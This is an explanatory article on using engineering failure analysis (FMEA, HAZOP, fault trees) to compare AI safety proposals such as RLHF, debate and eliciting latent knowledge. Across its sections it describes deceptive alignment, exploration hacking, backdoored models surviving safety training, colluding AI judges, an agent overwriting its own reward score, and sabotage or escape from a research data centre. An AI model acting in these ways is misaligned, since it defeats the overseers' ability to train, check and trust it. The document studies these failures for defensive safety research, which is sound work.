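# Methods for cataloguing failure modes to compare AI safety proposals

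## The terms used and where the methods come from

A failure-mode catalogue lists the conditions under which a plan for making an AI system safe would not work. AI safety researchers compile these catalogues to compare safety proposals. A safety proposal is a plan consisting of one or more techniques (such as a way of training or inspecting the system) and the assumptions those techniques need. Engineers working on missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors developed the main methods for cataloguing failures between about the 1950s and the 1970s. AI safety researchers have adopted much of the engineers' vocabulary along with the methods, though not always with the same meaning.

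### From cause to harm

A household smoke alarm can illustrate the terms. If its battery goes flat, that is the cause. The failure mode is that the alarm no longer sounds, either for smoke or when someone presses the test button. The effects spread upwards through the system: the unit is dead, the upper floor has no warning, and the people asleep there would not wake in time. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm in bad enough surroundings, and here it is a household sleeping under a dead alarm. Harm also requires a fire, so a family can live with the hazard for years without finding out.

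The engineering definitions behind these methods come largely from a US Department of Defense military standard, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). It defines a failure mode as the way an observer sees the failure, and the cause as the process or defect behind it. Engineers trace the effects at three levels: the item itself, the next level up, and the whole system. Modes and causes are easy to confuse. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), the Reliability Analysis Center's guide to the standard, gives the example of a transistor with a cracked die. The crack is the underlying mechanism, and the failure mode is the open circuit that someone would measure between two terminals from outside. One mode can have many causes. A smoke alarm, for example, may be silent because somebody painted over it, or because somebody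 took it down after cooking set it off too often.

In an AI example, a company trains a model by having people rate its answers. As the questions get harder, the model becomes more skilled than the raters (the cause), and their ratings stop tracking whether an answer is right (the failure mode). Training then rewards answers for being convincing, even when they are wrong. The effect is a model that gives confident wrong answers in subjects where people have trouble checking them. The model becomes a hazard once the company puts it into service. Harm follows when someone acts on a wrong answer, for instance when an engineer copies a false load limit into a design.

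Work on AI safety often uses "failure mode" more broadly than this. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use it for any circumstance that gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of not keeping the system safe. On that definition the raters' inability to judge is itself the failure mode, whereas a reliability engineer would call it a cause. The broader sense suits AI safety better because training techniques have no equivalent of the short list of known ways a transistor can break, with statistics on each. Researchers can instead state in advance the circumstances in which the reasoning behind a technique stops holding. The broader sense is also somewhat vague, since Dung and Mai put no number on "non-negligible", and a technique may meet one of its failure modes and still keep the system safe.

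### Working forwards and working backwards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst fills in a worksheet part by part, asking how each part can fail and what would follow. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Dussault (1983), in *The Evolution and Practical Applications of Failure Modes and Effects Analyses*, a survey for the US Air Force, calls the first kind of reasoning inductive and the second deductive. She also notes that the worksheet covers failures one at a time and leaves little room for what human operators do, whereas a fault tree can handle failures in combination and influences from outside the system.

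Suppose the smoke alarm runs on mains power with a battery as backup. An analyst going through the parts one at a time would write "flat battery: no effect, mains power continues" and then "power cut: no effect, battery takes over". Both entries are correct, but neither covers a power cut while the battery is flat. Someone starting from the accident, a family sleeping through a fire, would ask what could silence the alarm and would find that pair of failures almost at once. Fire, power cut and flat battery together form a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event. The set is minimal because any two of the three would not be enough to cause the accident.

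Working backwards also has a limit, because it only explains accidents that somebody has thought of. Engineers therefore tend to work in both directions, and often add an event tree, which runs forwards from an incident instead of from a part. For a fire, the tree might first ask whether the alarm sounds and, if it does, whether anyone wakes. Each answer starts a new branch, and each branch ends in an outcome.

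### A short history

It is hard to establish when FMEA began. The usual account starts with MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure from 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, also counts from that year but warns that both the date and the originating organisation vary from author to author. There is little documentary evidence for 1949. In its 1980 standard, the Department of Defense listed the documents it was replacing, a 1974 one for ships and a 1977 aeronautical one, and did not mention anything from 1949. Potts (1977), an Air Force captain, reviewed more than 700 articles, papers and books for the thesis *A Study of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* and reported that no military standard explained the method. This is weak evidence, because Potts evidently missed the 1974 standard for ships.

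Sources disagree about where FMEA began. The Reliability Analysis Center credits NASA. The foreword to *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001), published by SAE, the engineering society that covers cars and aircraft, dates the first formal methods to the early 1960s. Both accounts fit poorly with Dussault, who dates the standard worksheet formats to the 1950s, and NASA opened only in late 1958. On balance, an origin before NASA looks likely, and 1949 is plausible but not well documented.

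The history is better documented from the 1960s on. *Component Failure Effect on Systems* (Parkhill and Pauperas, 1963) describes how engineers at Douglas, a contractor on the Saturn rocket, ranked the components whose failure alone could cause the loss of the system. They called the ranking a "totem pole". The engineers lacked the time and money for traditional reliability methods, but the rocket had to be fit to carry people. SAE published a procedure for the aerospace industry in 1967, and by the 1980s FMEA was routine in aerospace design.

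The Department of Defense's 1980 standard excludes software, which matters when applying the method to AI. Its foreword also concedes that the analysis had done little to improve designs, chiefly because analysts worked apart from the designers and delivered their results too late. Comparing safety proposals before anyone has built the system at least avoids the problem of late results.

The origin of fault trees is clearer. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised them in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing, which adopted the technique for aircraft, also names Minuteman as the technique's first successful use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits the nuclear industry instead. That is probably wrong about who invented fault trees, but the nuclear industry did make them famous.

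Jackson and colleagues call the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the first large-scale application of fault trees and event trees. According to Wellock, in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's predecessor asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, in 1972 to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how bad it would be. There were no meltdowns to count, so Rasmussen proposed to estimate the chances of component failures, for which some operating data existed, and combine them along the many chains of failures that could end in an accident. The work took three years and cost $3 million. The event trees alone fill an appendix, the NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975).

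According to the NRC's own history, scarce data left the study's calculations uncertain, yet the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the work justified. Strong criticism of the figures led the commission to set up an outside review in 1977. Fault and event trees remained in use despite the dispute and became part of regulatory practice. This suggests that an account of how failures combine can be useful long before good probabilities are available.

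For AI systems, even listing the failure modes is difficult. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. A reactor has known components and a known operating range, but a large language model works in open-ended surroundings, its reasoning is opaque, and it can fail in ways that hide the errors in its output.

### The techniques under comparison

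Dung and Mai compare seven techniques. In the most familiar, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI does some or all of the judging, using a written set of principles, or "constitution". Weak-to-strong generalization trains a more capable model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect answers, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In experiments it has done so on some tasks but not others.

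In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The method assumes that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into pieces that weaker AIs can solve. The AIs are then trained to match what the person and AIs achieved as a team, and the process repeats with the improved AIs.

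In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that are associated with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is the most radical of the seven because the system would not be an agent. It would explain what it observes and answer questions, stating its uncertainty, but would not plan or pursue goals in the world.

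Alignment means getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what its makers intend. Researchers divide it into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the match between what training rewards and what the designers want. The example of the overstretched raters is a failure of outer alignment, because the designers wanted correct answers but training rewarded convincing ones. Inner alignment is the match between what training rewards and the goals the model learns. It can fail even when every rating is right. For example, a model rewarded only for honesty might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training.

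Deceptive alignment is a failure of inner alignment in which a model with other goals behaves as if it had the intended ones while its developers train or test it. This makes good test results unreliable evidence of alignment, because a deceptively aligned model would produce them too.

The safety tax is whatever developers give up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. Dung and Mai give the example of a rule to build only AI at the 2010 level. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the rule is useless because too many developers would have strong reasons to ignore it. Dung and Mai therefore count developers' low willingness or ability to accept the tax as a failure mode. An engineer would not list a customer's decision not to buy a smoke alarm among the alarm's failure modes, but the entry makes sense for an AI proposal because the harm from one developer's unsafe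 system may fall on everyone else.

### Why compare proposals by their failures

Researchers would have little use for a catalogue of failure modes if they had one technique that worked under all conditions. Dung and Mai doubt that they will get one, because catastrophic risks call for extreme reliability, while every technique depends on people who make mistakes and hardware that can fail. They quote the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which found that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". They also cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on a model that behaved badly whenever a certain piece of text appeared in the prompt. Three standard kinds of safety training, including RLHF, could together fail to remove this behaviour.

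Even a mathematical proof of safety would leave failure modes in their sense, because the formal definition of "safe" might omit some kind of catastrophe, or the proven system might perform so poorly that nobody uses it.

Dung and Mai instead favour defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that safety holds even if some of them fail. A developer who already relies on RLHF gains little from a second technique that fails in the same circumstances, however well it works otherwise. Dung and Mai therefore accept that research money should often go to a less dependable technique, provided it fails under different conditions from the others.

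The failure modes a proposal leaves uncovered therefore matter more than its average performance, and it helps to know which of these gaps are specific to one technique and which are shared by many. Debate has a specific gap where people are easier to persuade of a falsehood than of the truth. A shared gap appears if checking an answer is hardly easier than producing one. In that case, according to Dung and Mai's admittedly exploratory analysis, RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and debate all face difficulty, so a developer who used all four together would still have the gap.

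## Stating a proposal and looking for a case in which it fails

"Train AI systems by debate" is too vague to test. If a critic points out that a debater could win by changing the meaning of a word halfway through, a supporter can reply that a later version of debate prevents this. If the critic then objects that that version's theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, the supporter can switch to a third version. Each reply may be fair, but the critic never has a fixed plan to find fault with.

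A catalogue has to begin with a statement of the proposal detailed enough that somebody could show it to be wrong. The statement should specify the exact version, what each part has to achieve, what the proposal assumes, how capable the AI system is and where people will use it. It also has to define failure, and the definition can change the whole catalogue. For example, a system that refuses every question will cause no catastrophe and commit no unsafe act, but it fails by Dung and Mai's standard because hardly any developer would adopt it.

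### Training stories

In 2021, Evan Hubinger proposed a template for stating a safety proposal, called a "training story". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, restates its two parts. The training goal is what the developers want the model to be doing internally, and the training rationale is how and why they expect training to produce such a model. In that paper's proposal, the goal is a model that only makes predictions. The rationale is that training on large amounts of text is fairly unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and that tools for inspecting the model may cover the remaining risk. A critic can attack either part, by arguing that a pure predictor would still be dangerous or that training would produce something else.

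A training story also has to show that the proposal is competitive, meaning the model would not be much harder to build than the alternatives and could do the work people need.

*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories for SERI*, a 2022 summary that Hubinger did not vet, divides the template into eight headings. Four describe the plan: what the model should do, why that is desirable, what pushes training towards it, and what constraints the design must meet. The other four check the goal and the rationale, each for alignment and for competitiveness. The summary applies the headings to some of the proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger's earlier comparison on four criteria. One of these proposals would train agents in environments that reward cooperation. There were loose arguments that such agents would behave cooperatively, but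 no account of what inside them would keep them cooperative in other environments. The template helps expose such gaps before anyone runs an experiment.

### Four claims about debate, and their denials

The fullest statement of debate as a safety proposal is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). A safety case sketch outlines the argument a developer could one day make that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, a hypothetical AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, then the company resets the data centre. A second copy of the model answers researchers' questions but cannot run code, and it needs a separate safety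 argument. The sketch does not cover questions that involve value judgements.

Failure here means an "unacceptable outcome", so a few wrong answers do not count. Buhl and colleagues name three ways the agent could cause one: sabotaging research, smuggling out malicious code, or escaping from the data centre, but they work through only sabotage. Their argument rests on four claims, and a simple way to find failure modes is to suppose that each claim is false.

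The first claim is that training has brought the two debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do noticeably better with a different policy. The claim fails if training has missed a noticeably better policy. Training may have got stuck or, more worryingly, a model may be exploration hacking, which means avoiding a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a certain kind of counterargument because it does not want people to learn about it. Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main failure mode for this claim, though they admit that this is "mostly a hunch" and that they do not yet know how to rule it out.

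The second claim is that debaters at equilibrium give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. This could be false even if both debaters play perfectly, because the game might reward something other than correct answers. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over many debates, but a shared bias would not. If judges find long answers convincing, training will teach both debaters to write long answers. Some truths may also be hard to defend step by step. An experienced researcher can often tell that an experiment is not worth running without being able to prove it, and a debater with the same kind of judgement might lose to an opponent with a tidier argument.

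The third claim is that the error rate stays low once the agent is at work, because the company keeps training the agent on debates about its own actions and updates it at regular intervals. The claim fails if the work changes faster than the agent is updated. An agent that moves on to an unfamiliar kind of experiment could make many more mistakes than usual and take thousands of actions before the next update corrects it.

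The last claim is that the remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome. Suppose that sabotaging a research project takes at least 50 bad actions, and that the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and gets one in 1,000 wrong. It would take about ten bad actions per run, which is too few. But if their effects survived the reset, five runs would be enough. Buhl and colleagues list this failure mode and add that separate runs might even coordinate without communicating, because they all use the same model. The agent might also become more skilled through continued training and need only eight bad actions.

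They also give a version of the argument in terms of total loss. Let D be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of steps between updates, T the total number of steps, and ε′ the error rate left after training. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the loss is then at most on the order of

D·k·√T + D·ε′·T.

The first term comes from the delay in correcting the agent, and the second from errors that training never removes. Making the deployment four times as long doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so the remaining error rate matters more the longer the agent works. Both terms are proportional to D, so the argument covers only low-stakes settings. If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, the bound would be too large to be reassuring.

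Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong safety argument along these lines with current techniques. They wrote the sketch mainly to find out what research is missing. This partly answers the criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that alignment researchers tend to treat safety cases as justifications written after development, whereas safety engineers use them throughout a system's life.

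Denying the claims one by one finds only the failures that the argument already touches on. The sketch includes a supporting claim that its three routes to harm are the only relevant ones, but denying this only raises the possibility of a fourth, which someone would still have to identify.

### Builder and breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) organises this search as a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training an AI system, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which the proposal would fail. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story is implausible. If the builder succeeds, the breaker looks for another story. Otherwise the builder needs a new proposal.

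Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. For each plan the system might carry out, a neural network predicts what the vault's camera would show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose plans whose videos look good to them. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake may look just as good as one that protects it. But if the network can predict that the camera will show a convincing fake, it presumably has some internal representation of the swap. Christiano and colleagues want to train an extra part of the network, the "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using the network's internal representations.

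In the opening round, the builder suggests training the reporter on easy cases, where people are certain what happened, and hoping that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. The breaker describes a world in which the network and the people both use Bayes nets, or webs of linked probabilities, to model the world, but organise it differently. Training could then produce either of two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" puts what the network has computed into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two always agree in easy cases, so they do equally well in training. When the diamond has gone but the video looks normal, the human simulator will answer that it is still there. The builder cannot show that training would favour the translator, so the breaker wins the round.

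The builder next proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the videos truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gives wrong answers in training, which solves the earlier problem. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. In training, this reporter answers correctly whenever the direct translator does, so training still does not favor the direct translator. The reporter fails later, when the AI system finds an attack that relies on something no human knows, such as an obscure physical effect that corrupts the computer's memory.

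In the next round, the builder suggests using AI assistants, trained by debate or a similar method, to teach people whatever the network has learned. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants work as intended. The breaker can still reply that training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training assistants to explain it to people. The overseers would then still not know everything the network has learned. This counts as a failure only because a condition set at the start requires the builder to find a method that takes only slightly more resources than building the unsafe system. With unlimited resources, the builder might have won.

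In the breaker's counterexample, the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong, and there must be good reason to think that the model understood the question and knew the answer was wrong. The breaker does not have to show that the imagined world is likely, only that it is logically and physically possible.

This demanding standard may rule out proposals that would work in practice. For example, neural networks trained on easy questions may usually become direct translators, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that many optimists expect something like this. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate sketch, has since argued that experience with current models gives strong reason to expect them to generalize usefully from questions people can check to looser ones.

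Christiano and colleagues defend the standard mainly by arguing that a method that works on AI systems of about human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, since researchers can test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment takes. Even if they never find a solution, they expect to learn which warning signs to measure. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

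These are good reasons to do research this way, but weaker reasons to drop a proposal from a comparison. Probably every proposal fails in some possible world, so recording only that a proposal fails would not help anyone choose between them. Dung and Mai's definition is a more useful test for inclusion because it requires a non-negligible chance of failure. The breaker's stories can supply candidates for the catalogue, but someone then has to give a reason to expect each one, or something like it, in the real world.

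### Obfuscated arguments

Debate has already changed because of a failure mode that researchers found by trying it. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the debaters can keep narrowing their disagreement down to a single point that the human judge can check. In theory, this lets people judge questions far too complex for them to work through in full, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power.

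*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described tests of debate, many on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For instance, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient, so the researchers added cross-examination. In an AI debate, this means saving a copy of the debater at the time of each statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant.

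Barnes and Christiano found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which.

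Honest and dishonest arguments can look much the same to a judge. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time. An honest argument of the same length would pass every time, but the judge can't learn much from so small a difference without checking a large share of the steps. Rejecting all long arguments would not help either, because honest arguments can also be long. Two of the honest physics arguments had 20 to 30 parts before the debaters had finished half of them.

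This failure mode makes the second claim in the safety case false, since a debater could win with a wrong answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) offers one way to avoid it. In this version, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent who uses far more. But debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which gives up much of the benefit of focusing on one disputed point.

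### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back zooming in on parts of an argument and gives the debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, answers a question and divides her argument into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, not find the mistake. Alice then chooses a claim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She divides that claim in turn, and Bob's estimates for the new pieces settle the bet, except in the last round, when human judgement settles it. Alice wins more when Bob's error is larger, and the stakes rise with each round.

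Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she does this again in the next round, he will be off by about one point, so obfuscation gains her very little. An honest Alice does better, because if Bob keeps denying something true, he eventually has to contradict himself or the human judge. The stakes have risen by then, so she gains more than she has lost.

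The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she can answer every claim in her argument correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning small errors in the claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ × ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct is less stable. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 10.

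The difference affects how much training debate needs. If every claim in an argument rests on ten others, three levels deep, the argument ends in 1,000 basic points. Ignoring constant factors, the debaters need about ρ³ debates to get a useful training signal. That is 64 debates if ρ is 4, but 1,000 if ρ is 10, which is as many debates as there are basic points.

Without stability, Bob can still defeat a false argument, but Alice may lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. The redesign in effect exchanges one failure mode, in which false answers win, for another, in which true answers lose. That is a clear improvement if failure means catastrophe. If failure also includes developers refusing to use the method, whether the redesign is an improvement depends on how many useful questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows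 yet. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, since one wrong step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to software that checks proofs.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the work for other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the work should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. Barnes later added that the new protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. The original difficulty was telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a method that rejects both does not resolve it.

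Bob's side of the guarantee also has limits. The bound on the computation he needs grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round, so Alice can make only a few at a time. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has, so ordinary training would have to find him some other way. Whether it does depends on the first claim in the safety case, that training reaches the equilibrium. Irving adds that Bob must know roughly as much as Alice, because a much stronger Alice could hide flaws from him.

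The exact version matters here too. The 2025 paper's definition of stability left an error in its main theorem. Three co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses a new definition. If a catalogue listed only "stability" as an assumption of debate, readers could not tell which definition applies.

The new protocol also brings back an old failure mode. It has no cross-examination, so Alice could change the meaning of a word from one claim to the next. Each claim might be true on its own, and a judge who sees only the last one would not notice the change. Buhl and colleagues list this problem in their safety case and hope that a future protocol will combine the two designs.

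## Finding failure modes with safety-engineering methods

A redesign can easily create gaps like the one left by cross-examination, because one part often does several jobs. Safety engineers search for these gaps in a fixed order, so they rely less on somebody happening to think of the right objection. Their methods differ mainly in where the search starts, which might be a task the system has to perform, a flow of information, an accident or a command.

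### Failure mode and effects analysis

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps of FMEA for people who build machine-learning systems. The analyst lists everything the system has to do and asks how each function could go wrong. For each failure mode, they record the effect, the cause and any existing check that might reveal it. The team then uses scores for severity, likelihood and detection to help decide what to fix first.

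*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that neural networks, unlike a power grid, do not divide easily into parts with their own failure rates. For a safety proposal, it therefore makes more sense to list the functions of the training procedure, such as "the judge picks the correct answer", than the pieces of the model.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample row for training from human feedback. The component is the system's "alignment mechanism", such as RLHF. The failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", and the cause is "The training process rewards outputs that trick human reviewers." The effect is that the system takes "harmful, unprompted actions to achieve its goals", causing economic or physical damage.

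This row shows the format well, but a team would have to expand it before using it. A model can become deceptively aligned even if it never fools a reviewer during training, so that cause needs its own row, since better reviewers might remove one cause and leave the other. The effect also goes straight from training to damage in the world. An analyst following the 1980 military standard would fill in the steps between: the ratings stop being good evidence, the company's tests look reassuring, and the model goes into service. The row also has no entry for existing checks, although Touzet and colleagues say elsewhere that the chance of detection is extremely low.

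The debate safety case contains enough detail for fuller rows. In Buhl and colleagues' plan, a model that imitates human judges decides who has won each debate. As a final check on the agent's research papers, a "checker" version of the agent holds several debates about each paper, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The rows below draw on failure modes and checks from that plan.

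| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training finds the debaters' best strategies | A debater never tries an argument that would have earned a high reward | The debater avoids it so that training will not reinforce it | Training seems complete, but some wrong answers still win | Hold the prover fixed, train the estimator further and see whether the prover's reward drops |
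| The simulated judge decides as people would | Its verdicts favour one kind of answer | The judge model misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters | Debaters learn to give answers that people would have rejected | Test whether the judge model is capable of such deception |
| The checker stops flawed papers | A misleading paper passes | The checker looks for untrue claims, but every claim is true | Researchers adopt a poor method | Hold debates about the agent's actions while it prepares the paper |

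These checks are all proposals, whereas an ordinary worksheet lists existing ones. The check on the prover could also miss exploration hacking, which is hard to see from its row. Buhl and colleagues would count it as evidence against exploration hacking if the prover's reward holds steady while the estimator trains further. But both debaters belong to the same agent. If the estimator is also avoiding the winning counterargument, more training may not bring it out, and the prover's reward would then hold steady anyway.

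A team can also start from an existing list. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes 12 failure modes of AI systems, with their typical causes, warning signs and controls. For example, one warning sign of unsound reasoning is that the system contradicts itself when it repeats a task. The list covers systems of several AI agents as well as single models, but it doesn't include the effects of each failure, so the team has to work those out for its own setting. Pan and colleagues also advise retesting the affected parts after any change to the model, its prompt or its tools, since the old evidence may no longer hold.

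### HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for ways a process could depart from its intended course. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) traces the method to the 1970s and notes that it is widely used in the process industries, where the quantities of interest include temperature, pressure and flow. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes a guide to it, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

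In an outline of the procedure from the University of Idaho, the team first chooses a component and notes what its designers intended. It then combines a quantity, such as flow, with a guide word, such as "more" or "reverse", to describe a possible deviation. For each deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences and decides whether the existing protection is good enough. It repeats this with the other guide words before moving on to the next quantity.

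The flow can be data as well as a liquid or a gas. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies the method to systems that contain machine learning and includes the data and control signals that pass between their parts. In debate training, an obvious flow to examine is the feedback from judge to model. After every debate, the judge's verdict is intended to reach the debaters as a reward that reflects who argued for the right answer.

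The word "no" means that the verdicts never arrive. Suppose the software that retrains the agent crashes an hour into a 12-hour run. The agent can keep working for the remaining 11 hours without correction, although the safety case relies on regular updates to keep the agent's error rate down. An alarm for missed updates would be a simple remedy.

"More" could mean a stronger signal than the judge intended. If a judge leans only slightly towards one answer but the software records an outright win, training will treat a doubtful case like a clear one. "Less" could mean missing verdicts. Buhl and colleagues want a debate about every action the agent takes, but a company might save money by judging only one action in a hundred. A rare form of sabotage could then go unjudged for a long time.

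The obvious reading of "reverse" is a programming error that rewards the loser of each debate. The company would probably notice that quickly because the model's answers would get worse. A less obvious reading is that influence flows backwards, from the model to the judge. People who read thousands of AI-written arguments may gradually adopt the model's idea of a good argument, and their verdicts would then stop correcting it. Buhl and colleagues raise a related concern about the copy of the model that answers researchers' questions. It might persuade the researchers to give it more access, or they might come to rely on it so heavily that their own work suffers.

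The guide word "other than" prompts the team to consider what could replace the verdict. An agent with access to the score file might write in its own score. The simulated judge is also a substitute, since it stands in for a person, so the team finds the same problem that appeared in the worksheet.

The guide words only prompt the team, and someone still has to think of reading "reverse" as influence on the judge. The HAZOP–UML paper warns that the results become questionable if the boundary of the study is vague or the team has too many or too few guide words. There is also no systematic way to adapt the words to a new field. HAZOP also assumes that problems come from departures from the intended design, but if honest judges are confidently wrong and their verdicts reach the model as planned, the flow has no deviation.

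### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, called the top event. Logic gates connect it to its immediate causes, which are connected to their own causes in the same way. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does. The analyst stops at basic events, which need no further explanation for the analysis.

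Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by debate, then has staff review a sample of its programs before release. Without correction, the assistant would write programs with hidden security flaws. For the top event "harmful behaviour reaches users", a small tree might look like this:

- Harmful behaviour reaches users (AND)
  - Debate training leaves the behaviour in place (OR)
    - J: people cannot tell flawed programs from sound ones
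    - X: the debaters avoid arguments that would expose the flaws
  - The review before release misses the behaviour (OR)
    - J: people cannot tell flawed programs from sound ones
    - S: the sample contains no flawed programs

Both safeguards have to fail for the top event to happen, which sounds reassuring. But J appears under both. Written as a formula, the top event is

(J or X) and (J or S),

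which simplifies to

J or (X and S).

The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, {X, S} and {J}. If people cannot judge the programs, the debate judges reward flawed ones and the reviewers approve them, so a single cause defeats both safeguards.

If J, X and S each have a 10% chance of happening, independently of one another, each safeguard has a 19% chance of failing. Someone who overlooked the shared cause might multiply 19% by 19% and put the chance of both failing at 3.6%. The correct figure is 10.9%, of which J accounts for 10 percentage points.

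NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a cut set with one member as a single failure, and often a weak link that deserves attention first. The handbook also warns about cut sets whose members are very similar, such as the failures of several identical valves, because one manufacturing defect could make all the valves fail together even though the tree shows them as separate events.

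The same mistake is possible in the coding example. If the analyst had listed "debate judges cannot assess programs" and "reviewers cannot assess programs" as two basic events, the tree would have shown a cut set with two members, and the proposal would have looked safer than it was. An analyst can avoid this by checking whether the members of each cut set could have the same cause. Here they clearly could, especially if the judges and reviewers have similar training.

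Replacing the human reviewers with an AI system would not necessarily help, because RLAIF shares RLHF's difficulty with outputs that are hard to evaluate. Dung and Mai also list collusion as a failure mode for RLAIF, since the AI that produces the outputs might cooperate with the AI that judges them. Collusion would be another event in the tree that could appear under both safeguards.

An analyst can also invert the tree to find what would prevent the accident. In the coding example, the company has to prevent J and at least one of X and S. Improving the sampling or the debaters' behaviour can't make up for people's inability to recognise a flaw, so the company has a reason to pay for better tools for judges before it pays for a larger sample.

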